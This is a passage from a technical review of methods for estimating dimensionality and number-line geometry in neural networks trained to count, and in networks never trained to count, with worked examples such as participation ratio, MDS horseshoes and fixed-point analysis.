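The procedure gives the right number of dimensions in the first two rows and one dimension in the last two. A flipped axis produces an especially large error. If a picture lies at +1 along the second direction but the second half's MDS gives it a coordinate of −1, the regression predicts −1 and the squared error is 4. Leaving the axis out would have given a squared error of only 1.

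Random signs alone would not produce a peak at three. If each axis had an even chance of being flipped, every axis, including the first, would worsen the fit on average, and the best fit would be at the smallest number of dimensions tested. An axis that is otherwise identical in the two halves improves the fit on average only if its sign matches in more than three-quarters of the splits. Many programs set the sign by a rule, such as making the coordinate with the largest absolute value on each axis positive. This works well when the pictures have a long tail on one side of the axis, because that coordinate will nearly always be in the tail. When the pictures are spread symmetrically, the rule is little better than chance.

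Axes with similar variances also tend to rotate into each other between halves. With 2,500 pictures in each half and normally distributed activity, two axes whose variances differ by 10% would typically turn by about 15 degrees. If the variances differ by only 3%, the typical turn is around 50 degrees, close to the point where the axis stops helping. Later eigenvalues are usually closer together, so their axes are less stable. If activity spread equally in ten directions, the axes found in each half would be almost arbitrary, and the procedure would return far fewer than ten dimensions.

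If the analysis was done as the methods section describes, three is the number of leading axes that both halves find separately, in the same order and with the same sign. This shows that the halves are consistent in those axes, but it isn't the number of dimensions that the activity fills. Rotating the second half's coordinates to align with the first half's would remove most of the penalty, and we would then expect $R^2$ to keep rising well past three dimensions.

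Neither the article nor the preprint mentions such an alignment. According to the Summerfield Lab's repository, the analysis is in main.m, a MATLAB script in the neural coding folder, and the recordings are available in MATLAB and Python formats. Someone would have to read the code to learn whether the script aligns the halves, how it sets the signs, and which of the published descriptions it follows. Running the analysis with and without an alignment step would test the effect of alignment directly. If the peak stayed at three with alignment, mismatched axes could not explain it.

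The network's design is another reason to doubt that three dimensions contain all the information the recurrent layer passes on. The positions of five letters have ten coordinates, two per letter. The map layer marks the cells that contain letters by weighting its inputs and applying a soft threshold. To be able to mark every possible set of up to five of the 36 cells, such a layer needs inputs that span at least ten dimensions. If the network's maps are accurate, the activity that reaches the map layer must therefore have at least ten dimensions at the end of a trial. Most of these dimensions could have small variances, and averaging over glimpses may shrink them further.

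The error bars in the preprint's figure show the standard error over 1,000 splits, which is about 1/32 of the standard deviation between splits. All the splits reuse the same 5,000 pictures, so the bars don't show how much the result would vary with new pictures or other training runs. Running more splits would shrink the bars without adding that information.

### The participation ratio

The *participation ratio* needs neither a threshold nor a peak. It summarizes all the eigenvalues in one number:

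$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is $k$ if $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates. For eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, PR is $10^2/(36+9+1)$, or 2.17, which is less than 3 because the variance is spread unequally over the three directions. PR can't exceed the number of units. *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences* (2020) applies PR to the covariance of neurons' trial-to-trial fluctuations to measure how many directions the variability spreads over.

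Noise raises the participation ratio (PR). Suppose a recording of ten units has eigenvalues of 6, 3, 1 and seven zeros, and independent noise adds 0.5 to each. PR rises to $15^2/58.5$, or 3.85, although the signal hasn't changed.

Having too few stimuli lowers it, because a small sample makes some directions look more important than they are. If $N$ units vary independently and equally, the true PR is $N$, but the estimate from $n$ pictures is about

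$$\frac{Nn}{N+n}$$

For 1,024 such units, this comes to 726 with 2,500 pictures and 91 with 100 pictures.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both errors in measurements on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each row of its table is the average state for one token, a word or piece of a word, over many contexts. How much the state varies with context determines the noise in the average, and this variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. The upward error therefore differed greatly among the very networks under comparison. To remove the errors, the analysis splits the contexts into two halves and takes the participation ratio of the covariance between the halves:

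$$C_{12}=\frac{1}{2n}\left(X_1^{\top}X_2+X_2^{\top}X_1\right)$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain averages for the same $n$ tokens, taken over different contexts. Noise that is independent in the two halves cancels out on average. Unlike the counting network's analysis, this analysis does not need to match separately derived axes, because both tables have the original units as columns and the same tokens as rows.

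*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) instead corrects the PR formula for the limited number of samples. An extension also removes the contribution of noise, and a variant measures dimensionality locally, in small neighbourhoods of the cloud of points.

### Repeated stimuli

*Cross-validated PCA* uses two responses to every stimulus. The researcher finds the components $v_i$ in the first set of responses, $a_s$, and then multiplies each stimulus's score in that set by its score in the second set, $b_s$, on the same component:

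$$\hat s_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}(a_s\cdot v_i)(b_s\cdot v_i)$$

Each set is mean-centered. Along a direction with a signal variance of 2 and a noise variance of 3, ordinary PCA finds a variance of about 5. The product of the two sets' scores averages about 2, because the noise in one set is unrelated to the noise in the other. For a direction of pure noise, the average is zero, so a researcher can count the components whose $\hat s_i$ is reliably above zero. A flipped or rotated axis is not a problem, because both scores use the same $v_i$.

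Two repeats per stimulus are also enough to remove the effect of noise, on average, from some related measures. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves this for a measure of how much two systems' representations differ. With two trials per stimulus, the paper's split-trial estimator has the same expected value as it would for noiseless responses. If the total number of trials is fixed, using only two per stimulus lets an experimenter test the most stimuli.

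For the counting network, the researcher would first have to decide what counts as a repeat. If a repeat is the same picture with the same glimpses, the activity is identical every time. There is then no noise to remove, every direction with any variance counts as signal, and a plot of all the eigenvalues is more informative than a single number of dimensions. If a repeat is the same picture with twelve newly drawn glimpse positions, activity that depends on those positions counts as noise. If a repeat keeps only the number of letters the same, activity that depends on the letters' positions also counts as noise, and at most four dimensions remain.

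### Holding out units as well as trials

Scores can also come from other units. The researcher divides both the pictures and the units into two groups, which cuts the table of activations into four blocks:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}X_{11}&X_{12}\\X_{21}&X_{22}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat X_{22}=X_{21}\,(X_{11})_k^{+}\,X_{12}$$

The lower right block contains the responses of the held-out units to the held-out pictures, and the formula predicts it from the other three blocks. $(X_{11})_k$ is the best approximation of the upper left block with $k$ dimensions. The plus sign denotes its pseudoinverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix counterpart of division. Suppose each group has one picture and one unit. The first unit responds with 1 to the first picture and 3 to the second, and the second unit responds with 2 to the first picture. If the activity has one dimension, the second unit should respond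 to the second picture with $3\times 2/1 = 6$. Using too many dimensions can make this prediction worse, because the prediction isn't fitted to the held-out responses.

Even proper cross-validation doesn't always give a definite answer. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) analyses recordings of 49 neurons in a monkey performing 27 different movements. Earlier conjectures about the dimensionality of such activity ranged from 7 to 20 or more. A method that holds out scattered entries of the data table had its smallest error at 13 dimensions, but the error of a method that holds out blocks kept falling as dimensions were added. The paper concludes only that the true dimensionality is probably high.

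*Shared variance component analysis* combines held-out time points with two separate groups of neurons. It finds pairs of directions, one in each group, along which the groups' activity varies together during the training period, and then checks whether they still vary together at other times. Variation that occurs in only one neuron can't pass this test. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) applies it to six recordings from roundworms, a larval zebrafish and mice. It also repeats the analysis on random subsets of neurons and fits the power law

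$$\text{dimensionality}\approx\alpha\,(\text{number of neurons})^{\beta}$$

because the result depends on how many neurons were recorded. A comparison between the 1,024 units of the counting network and a few hundred neurons from a monkey should therefore use equally large random samples of both.

### How the choice of data changes the estimate

The number of stimuli sets an upper limit on the estimate, since $n$ different responses span at most $n-1$ dimensions after their mean is subtracted. Below that limit, the estimate depends on how the stimuli vary. For example, keeping the letters in fixed positions in the counting network's pictures would remove the variation in activity that depends on position, and probably lower the estimate, even though the network would be the same.

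Dimensionality estimates from brain recordings also depend on how long the researchers record. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) reports that dimensionality is lower when a stimulus is present than during ongoing activity. It also shows that the estimate changes with the number and duration of trials, and examines how it changes with the number of neurons. A fair comparison between two conditions has to hold all three constant.

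Averaging removes dimensions. The dimensionality analysis seems to average each picture's twelve states, which would remove the ramping of the counting network's units over the glimpses. Averaging again over the 1,000 pictures of each number leaves only five points. Dimensionality can therefore be high for the single states and low for the five averages.

It also matters whether the researcher records a unit's summed input or its activation, after the nonlinear function $f$. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks whose connections combine random weights with a simple structure described by two vectors, $m$ and $n$. When the network receives an external input $I$, the average total input to unit $i$ is

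$$\mu_i=\kappa m_i+I_i$$

where $\kappa$ is a single number that depends on the activity of the whole network. However many units there are, these averages stay in the plane spanned by $m$ and $I$, while the random weights add smaller variation in the other directions. The firing rates are the tanh of the inputs, which flattens large values more than small ones, so they can bend out of the plane.

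The counting network's function $f$, which multiplies negative values by 0.1, has a similar effect. Suppose that one variable drives two units in opposite directions, and that their summed inputs for three stimuli are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1). These points lie on a straight line, so PR is 1. After $f$, the activations are (−0.1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −0.1), which form a V. The second dimension now has 18% of the variance and PR is 1.4, although the units still encode only the one variable.

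### One variable can need many linear dimensions

All the estimators so far, except the local variant of PR, count straight directions. Jazayeri and Ostojic call this number the *embedding dimension* and distinguish it from the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent variables needed to specify a point in the cloud. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies any point on it, but an embedding dimension of two. If the ring is twisted, its embedding dimension may be much higher.

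Jazayeri and Ostojic describe such a ring in Chaudhuri and colleagues' recordings of mouse neurons that respond to head direction. Position on the ring corresponded to head direction, but the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger than one. Low and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of navigating mice. Much of the activity had about three intrinsic dimensions, two of which corresponded to the animal's location, and its embedding dimension was again much larger. Jazayeri and Ostojic add that most methods overestimate both kinds of dimension when the data are noisy.

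Number is a single variable, but the shape of its tuning curves determines how many linear dimensions it takes up. The next table compares three invented populations that respond only to the numbers 1 to 5. In the first, every unit's response changes linearly with number. The second has one unit that prefers each number, and each unit has a logarithmic Gaussian tuning curve of width 0.5, as in the earlier example. The third also has one unit for each number, but each unit responds only to its own number.

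| Tuning curves | Variables | PR | Components for 80% of variance | Dimensions needed to contain all five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic Gaussians | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| One number per unit | 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |

Narrower peaks raise the embedding dimension, even though all three populations encode only number, so finding several dimensions is not evidence against a code for a single quantity. The embedding dimension still matters because a linear readout, such as the counting network's last layer, can separate only what lies in different linear directions.

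Finding few dimensions doesn't show which variables they encode. The single-picture responses in the split-half analysis depend on how many letters there are, where they are, and where the gaze falls, so some or all of the three leading axes could encode position. The analysis never uses the number labels, and shuffling them would give the same three dimensions.

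## What does a number line in a low-dimensional plot show?

Thompson and colleagues drew the curved number line from the units' mean responses to the five numbers, which are five points in a 1,024-dimensional space. They calculated the ten Euclidean distances between these points and used classical MDS to place the points in a plane, where the numbers 1 to 5 appear in order along a curve. They infer from this plot and the split-half analysis that the network has learned a low-dimensional representation with a mental number line in its first dimension.

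### Five points in a plane

Five points span at most four dimensions, so the plane that MDS finds always contains at least half of their variance, even if the points are all equally far apart. A tidy plot is therefore weak evidence that the activity has few dimensions.

Plotting averages also obscures how much of the activity the line accounts for. Suppose number explains only 1% of the variance among single pictures. Averaging over 1,000 pictures shrinks the other 99% to about 0.1% of the original variance, a tenth of the variance due to number, so the five means would still form a clean line. The same line might not appear in a plot of single pictures. The split-half analysis used single pictures, so its first dimension may not be the first axis of the plot.

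The order of the points is more informative. If the five points fell along the curve in random order, they would be in ascending or descending numerical order only one time in 60. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but almost anything that changes gradually with number would also produce this order.

### Why gradual change produces a curve

In the random-step model of irrelevant variation, each unit's mean response changes by a random amount from one number to the next. With 1,024 units, the randomness nearly averages out, and the squared distance between two numbers is almost proportional to the difference between them. If neighbours are one unit apart, the squared distances are

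$$D^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&3&4\\1&0&1&2&3\\2&1&0&1&2\\3&2&1&0&1\\4&3&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The distances themselves are 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 for numbers that differ by 1, 2, 3 and 4. No straight line has such distances, because on a straight line 1 and 5 would be four times as far apart as 1 and 2. For this matrix, the MDS coordinate of number $i$ on axis $k$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{5}}\,\cos\frac{\pi k\,(i-\tfrac12)}{5},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/10)}$$

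The four eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are 2.62, 0.72, 0.38 and 0.28. The next table gives the coordinates on the first two axes, with the first axis flipped so that small numbers are on the left.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | −0.97 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Axis 2 | 0.44 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.44 | 18% |

The points form a U with the numbers in order, and the plane contains 84% of the variance. Yet the activity fills all four available dimensions, since each added item moves it in a new direction, and nothing in the model depends on number as such. The random drift that produced graded tuning curves and an excess of units preferring 1 or 5 also produces the curved number line. Adding more points would hardly change this result. According to a comment on the forum post *The purposeful drunkard*, the first component accounts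 for at least 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance in a random walk.

Statisticians call this shape a *horseshoe*. It often appears when they apply MDS or PCA to data with an underlying order, such as plant species along a slope. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics after finding two horseshoes, one for each party, in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. In their model of one party, the members stand at evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. The dissimilarity between members $i$ and $j$ is

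$$P(i,j)=1-e^{-|i-j|/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of members. This is close to the true distance for neighbours but grows too slowly for members far apart. If the distances were exact at every range, MDS would return a straight line.

Diaconis and colleagues put $P$ in the place of the squared distances, centred it, and let $n$ grow until the matrix became a continuous function. The eigenvectors then turn into sine and cosine waves. With $x$ as a member's position on the line, the first two are approximately

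$$f_1(x)=\sin\!\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big),\qquad f_2(x)=\cos\!\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. From one end of the line to the other, $f_1$ passes through slightly more than half a wave and $f_2$ through about one full wave. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe whose ends curl slightly inward, so the order has to be read along the curve instead of from the first axis alone. Diaconis and colleagues note that using $|i-j|$ directly in place of $P$, as in the matrix above, leads to similar waves.

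In their voting model, each bill divides the line at a random point and members on opposite sides vote differently, so two members disagree on more bills the farther apart they are. Monotonic units that switch on at different numbers would divide the number range in the same way, so a layer of them would produce a horseshoe without any peaked units.

### Order, spacing and curvature

Numerical order in the plot shows that mean activity is more similar for neighbouring numbers than for distant ones, but not which feature of the pictures makes it similar. In the House votes example, the MDS order mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal the members were, but two Republicans with the same rating of 15% ranked 248th and 373rd. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same one. MDS had ordered members by how similarly they voted,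 which is related to ideology but not the same. MDS also doesn't determine which end of the line is which, since reversing the line leaves the distances unchanged.

The points in the counting network's plot could be in order simply because the network is more active for more letters. If every unit's activation were a fixed value multiplied by a common factor $g(n)$ that rises with number, the five points would lie in order on a straight line. To check whether the order remains without this effect, a researcher can divide each mean response vector by its length before calculating distances.

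Area grows in proportion to number in these pictures, so it could also produce the order of the points. If every unit responded in proportion to area, the points would be evenly spaced along a straight line. Thompson and colleagues place their plot next to one from a brain-imaging study by Karami and colleagues, which better separates number from area. Volunteers in that study saw 6, 10, 17 or 29 dots, and the plot has a separate point for each type of stimulus, marked with its number and total area. If area explained the order, displays with equal areas would lie close together whatever their number. The counting network's plot has only one point per number, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

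The spacing between neighbouring numbers shows how much the mean activity changes with each added item, but a low-dimensional plot distorts it. In the random-step example, all neighbours are exactly 1 apart in the full activity space. In the plane they are 0.71 apart, and along the first axis the gaps are 0.37, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.37. Someone reading only the first axis would wrongly conclude that the network separates 2 from 3 better than 1 from 2. Spacing should therefore be measured in the full space.

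Shrinking gaps between neighbouring numbers don't establish a logarithmic number scale, even when the distances are accurate. In the invented population with one logarithmic Gaussian unit per number, the gaps shrink from 1.15 to 0.79, 0.51 and 0.35, but they would also shrink if the network tracked only the letters' horizontal spread.

Curvature shows that the units don't all change in proportion to a single quantity. Units that level off, units with peaks and random drift can all bend the line. A bend can be useful because, if the points lie on a U, a weighted sum of activations can be largest for a middle number such as 3. On a straight line, any weighted sum that changes at all is largest at one end. The plot doesn't show whether the counting network uses the bend in this way, because it doesn't include the network's output.

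### A robot arm that counts balls

Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, looked for the same signs in a network that counts up to ten. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited coloured balls one after another. At each ball, the network received an image and the positions of two of the arm's joints. Its recurrent part had two layers of 512 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which use learned gates to control how much of their old state to keep. The network predicted joint positions along the way and gave the count at the end.

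With only 94 training sequences, the best version of the robot network reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a network that received only images. Both had visual layers pretrained to recognise objects. Pretraining helped the robot network but harmed the image-only one. Without it, they reached 90.1% and 75.4% respectively.

In one LSTM layer, activity rose with number in 144 units, fell in 140, and showed no significant selectivity in the remaining 228. These groups include all 512 units, so there is no category for units whose activity peaks at a particular number, yet Shangguan and colleagues show three such units, with peaks at 2, 5 and 8. Their methods section defines number-selective units as those above the 90th percentile on a selectivity index. A tenth of the units in any network would meet that definition, so the count is not evidence about this network.

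They measured spacing by the full distances between the mean responses to neighbouring numbers. These distances shrank as the numbers grew, and a logarithmic function fitted the decline better than a linear one ($R^2$ of 0.45 against 0.25), though both left more than half of the variation unexplained. With only nine distances from 1 to 10, the Akaike criterion favours the logarithmic function by a factor of only about 4, if both functions have two parameters and the distances are independent.

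On a true logarithmic number line, the distance between $n$ and $n+1$ should be proportional to $\ln(1+1/n)$, which falls from 0.69 to 0.11 over this range. Testing whether the measured distances follow that curve would be more informative than comparing two general shapes. The training data may also have contributed to the decline, since the dataset contained 405 sequences with one ball but only 40 with ten, and the network may separate numbers more widely when they appear more often in training.

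Shangguan and colleagues also used PCA to plot activity in the visual layers. The numbers formed a line in the pretrained robot network and a U in the image-only networks. They consider the U worse for telling numbers apart because 1 and 10 may be close together. But gradual change normally produces a U, and in the random-step example the two ends of the U are the points farthest apart. Distances in the full activity space would show whether 1 and 10 were close.

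### Rotation, and what shuffling left intact

To study the LSTM's activity over time, Shangguan and colleagues used jPCA, a method that looks for planes in which the activity rotates. They fitted the rule $\dot x = Mx$, in which the matrix $M$ determines how the state $x$ changes, and extracted the part of $M$ that describes pure rotation:

$$M_{\text{skew}}=\tfrac12\,(M-M^{\top})$$

In the plane they found, the angle of the network's final state increased by 30.6 degrees per ball and had a correlation of 0.97 with the count. The final state moved through about three-quarters of a circle as the count went from one ball to ten. They conclude that the network counts by going through a single rotation.

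Random drift gives similar numbers. If we extend the random-step example to ten points and plot the first two MDS axes, the points circle the centre in order. The angle increases by about 30 degrees per point and correlates with position at 0.99. jPCA chooses its plane differently, so this doesn't reproduce the robot analysis, but it shows that an orderly angle alone doesn't establish a rotating counter. Shangguan and colleagues also report that rotation explained 100% of the variance of the fitted dynamics in every condition. A result of exactly 100% suggests the fit may have allowed only rotation.

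In another experiment, they shuffled the joint positions among the sequences in each training batch, so that the arm's movements no longer matched the images. The next table compares networks trained on 94 sequences, without pretraining. The last row is the rank correlation between neural distance and numerical difference in the second LSTM layer.

| | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Counting accuracy | 90.1% | 90.2% |
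| Error in predicted joint positions (×100) | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Correlation of neural and numerical distance | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Across all the conditions they compared, shuffling changed this correlation by at most 0.02, and the rotation also persisted. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the motor signals act as a *structural prior*, an extra task that steers learning toward well-organised activity, rather than supplying information for counting. The result shows at least that the number line doesn't depend on a correct match between movement and vision.

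The network could also find the answer by counting steps and ignoring both the images and the arm, because a sequence with $N$ balls always has $N$ steps. The experiments don't rule out this simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves the number of steps unchanged, and the image-only networks couldn't use it because they received either the last image or an average over all the images. An LSTM that received only images would test whether the robot's advantage came from motor signals or from recurrence. Sequences in which the arm sometimes pauses or returns to a ball would separate the count from elapsed time. Thompson and colleagues' network avoids this confound because every picture gets twelve glimpses.

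### Two number lines in one network

A number line is more convincing if it predicts what a network will do with numbers outside its training range. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* (2026) describes networks trained on problems that required counts up to 5 and tested on counts up to 9. An output tracked the running total at every time step, and the network received this total back as input. The networks generalised to the larger counts. Their activity drifted continuously, and their reaction times grew linearly with the length of the count.

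The study found two number lines in the activity. The network used one to retrieve the starting value quickly and the other to count slowly from there. Suppose a network starts at 3 and counts two more. The number 3 is first a value to retrieve and then the current total, and the activity may differ between the two. A plot that averages over time would merge these states and could show only one line. Some ordering of the states was expected, since training required a correct running total at each step, but the separation into two lines is more surprising.

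Generalisation was best when the activity stayed within linear regimes that the network had visited during training. This may be because, under the update rule, each count can move the state by the same amount in the same direction as long as every unit stays on a straight part of its function $f$. The steps that lead from 1 to 5 then also lead on to 9. Once some units reach a bend in $f$, the same input moves the state differently. A static plot of the numbers 1 to 5 could look the same for a network that continues correctly to 9 and for one that fails at 6.

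### What following activity over time adds

Five averaged points don't show how the network gets from one to the next, or whether it would stay at any of them. To find out, researchers look for *fixed points*, states that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input is constant. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the rule is approximately linear:

$$h_t\approx h^*+J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*)$$

The matrix $J$ contains the effect of each unit's activation on every unit one step later. Its eigenvalues determine how a small displacement changes over time. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, 28% of the displacement remains after twelve steps, compared with 89% for an eigenvalue of 0.99. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. A row of fixed points with an eigenvalue near 1 along the row is a *line attractor*, which can hold a running total between inputs.

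States that lie along a line are not enough to establish a line attractor. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) reports that activity recorded from monkeys at the start of each trial was compatible with a line attractor, but notes that demonstrating one would require identifying the dynamics around those states.

The analysis can also show which inputs move the state. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* (2026) applies it to networks trained to judge causes. The left eigenvectors of the linearised rule give the directions in which an input must push the state to move it along a line attractor toward the answer "true". The equivalent test for a counting network would check whether a glimpse of a new letter pushes the state along the number line.

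Order can also arise without a line in the initial activity. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024) describes a recurrent network that learns the ranks of seven items, A to G, and judges pairs of them. The activity was not arranged in a line by rank when the first item appeared, but the network still solved the task through an oscillation during the delay before the second item. A plot of the activity at the first item's appearance would not have shown how the network kept track of order.

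A researcher could use Thompson and colleagues' recordings to test directly whether the line reflects a running count or the total area in view. The glimpse positions and the letters are known, so the researcher can work out how many different letters the network has looked at by each glimpse. If the network keeps a running count, its state should move along the line when it looks at a new letter and stay put when it returns to an old one. If the line reflects the total area in view, it could appear from the first glimpse, because each glimpse includes a compressed view of the surroundings.

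### Geometry and dynamics across architectures

The shape of a curve also depends on how the network is built. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three binary inputs, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They combined four recurrent designs, two activation functions, three layer sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and trained each combination 30 times per task.

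They compared the geometry of pairs of networks by reducing each network's activity to its main components, then finding the linear transformations that made the two networks' activity most correlated. On all three tasks, the geometry differed systematically between network designs and between activation functions. Some trained networks resembled untrained networks with the same activation function more than they resembled trained networks with a different one.

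The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three binary values, and other designs had very similar arrangements. In the sine wave task, each oscillation had a single fixed point in its middle. In the addition task, all the designs had an approximate line attractor, though the fixed points still differed by activation function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so this comparison somewhat overstates how much the networks share.

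The addition task is the closest of the three to counting, since a running count is a sum. Networks with the simplest update rule added up the signal along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1. Gated networks used essentially the same strategy but spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. Two networks can therefore add in the same way but give different estimates of dimensionality. If a counting network's curve resembles one from the parietal cortex, the choice of activation function may be part of the reason. Retraining the network with tanh would show how much the resemblance depends on that choice.

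Researchers have since used these methods to study how individual networks differ. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) finds the fixed points of each network trained to accumulate context-dependent evidence and analyses the linear dynamics around them. Networks with different architectures can even use different strategies. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) found that recurrent networks trained on a number task keep a single count that steps up and then down, while transformers solve the same task differently.

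## Do networks that were never trained on number show the same signs?

Peaked tuning curves, a better fit on a logarithmic scale and a curved number line could all come from the pictures and the network's wiring, without any training. To find out what training adds, researchers run the same analyses on a *baseline*, a network that has not learned to count but is otherwise as similar as possible. Suppose a sign appears in 95% of networks trained to count and in 90% of untrained ones. Finding it then multiplies the odds that a network has learned to count by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the sign appeared in just 5% of untrained networks, the factor would be 19.

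The same problem arises in work on object recognition. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* compares trained and untrained convolutional networks with a human visual area, starting from the observation that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training. Most of the evidence about number also comes from convolutional networks, which have no memory, so it applies only partly to recurrent networks.

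### Number units in an object-recognition network

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs to name the main object in each. It chose the correct category out of 1,000 for 49.9% of new photographs. They then removed the layers that name the object and showed the rest of the network 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers (1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30) and three stimulus sets. Of the 37,632 units in the last remaining layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the two-way analysis of variance for number selectivity.

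These units resembled neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Every number in the range had some units that preferred it, but 78% of the units preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6. Gaussians fitted the average tuning curves better on each of three compressed scales than on the linear one, with no significant difference among the three. The width of the curves grew with the preferred number on the linear scale (r = 0.96) but showed no significant trend on the logarithmic scale (r = 0.20). Nasr and colleagues also trained a small separate network to judge from the selective units' responses whether two images contained the same number of dots. It reached 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

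Nasr and colleagues see this as an explanation of how animals can have a sense of number without learning it. The result also gives researchers who study networks trained to count a reason for caution, because peaked tuning curves that fit better on a logarithmic scale can evidently appear without such training.

### Networks with random weights

An earlier simulation suggested that even training on objects might be unnecessary. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, built a network whose first layer had fixed filters for small light and dark spots and whose second layer had random weights. They trained only a simple readout to judge which of two sets had more items. The network's Weber fraction, roughly the proportional difference it needed to tell two numbers apart, was about 0.35. After the second layer learned from unlabeled images of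 sets, the fraction fell to 0.20.

Kim and colleagues (2021) then reported number-tuned units in a convolutional network with random weights. KAIST, their university, attributes the tuning to the statistics of random feedforward wiring. By chance, some later units combine inputs from earlier units whose responses rise with number and others whose responses fall, which can produce a response that peaks at one number. An abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) reports number tuning in a trained image network after its weights were randomly shuffled. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys the arrangement that training produced.

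Nasr and Nieder compared an object-recognition network before and after training. Before training, an average of 16.9% of units were selective for numbers from zero to four across 100 sets of random weights, compared with 10.5% after training. The average tuning curves had a similar shape, but they varied much more before training, with an average standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 after. Preferences in the untrained network were also concentrated at the two ends of the range, but they were more even after training. This excess at the ends, the first signature reported for the counting network, was therefore more typical of this network before training than after.

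The test closest to the counting network's range is in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*. It presented images of one to five circles to a two-layer network of simulated spiking neurons that inhibit their neighbours. The average tuning curves widened with number, and a Gaussian fitted them better on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one ($R^2$ of 0.93 against 0.90). More units preferred 5 than any other number (29%). The paper also describes an excess at 1, but only 16% of units preferred 1. If every unit had a preferred number, 2, 3 and 4 averaged 18% each, so the excess was only at the upper end of the range.

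Two details of this experiment further weaken its tuning curves as evidence for a code for number. All the circles were the same size, so total area grew with number. The program also drew new random weights between the layers for every image, so a unit had no lasting connections that could have made it a detector of threes. When the researchers showed the same network handwritten digits, the logarithmic scale again fitted slightly better (0.45 against 0.42), although an untrained network has no information about which digit stands for a larger number.

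### What happens with more images

Zhang and Wu challenged the claim that the object-recognition network had number units. They repeated the selectivity test on a network of the same design but varied the number of images per condition (each combination of number and stimulus set) from 5 to 100. With 20 images instead of seven, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it was zero. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units passed with seven images, and this share also fell quickly as they added images. But in a network they had trained to name the number of dots, 68.4% of units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per condition.

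Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images compared with the tens of thousands of units. But each unit is tested separately, so adding units increases the number of false positives without changing their share. A unit that responds to nothing has a 1% chance of showing a significant effect of number and a 99% chance of passing each of the other two tests. About 1% of such units, or 370 of the 37,632, would pass all three tests. Nasr and colleagues found 3,601, about ten times as many, so most of those units must have responded to something related to number.

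The decline has more to do with the two tests in which a unit passes by showing *no* significant effect. Suppose a unit responds to number, but its average response is also higher for one stimulus set than for another by a quarter of the standard deviation between images. With 16 numbers and $s$ images per condition, each set has $16s$ images, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{16s}}$$

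in units of that standard deviation. The table shows how often the unit would pass a comparison of the two sets at p < 0.01.

| Images per condition | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.134 | 1.9 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.079 | 3.2 | 28% |
| 80 | 0.040 | 6.3 | 0.01% |

The unit itself is the same in all three rows.

Units that respond to nothing would still pass about 1% of the time, however many images the researcher used, so a share below 1% means that nearly all the active units respond measurably to differences between the sets. Zhang and Wu's result of zero is strong evidence that the object-recognition network had no units that respond purely to number. However, the 81% accuracy on the matching task suggests that the network's activity still contains some information about number.

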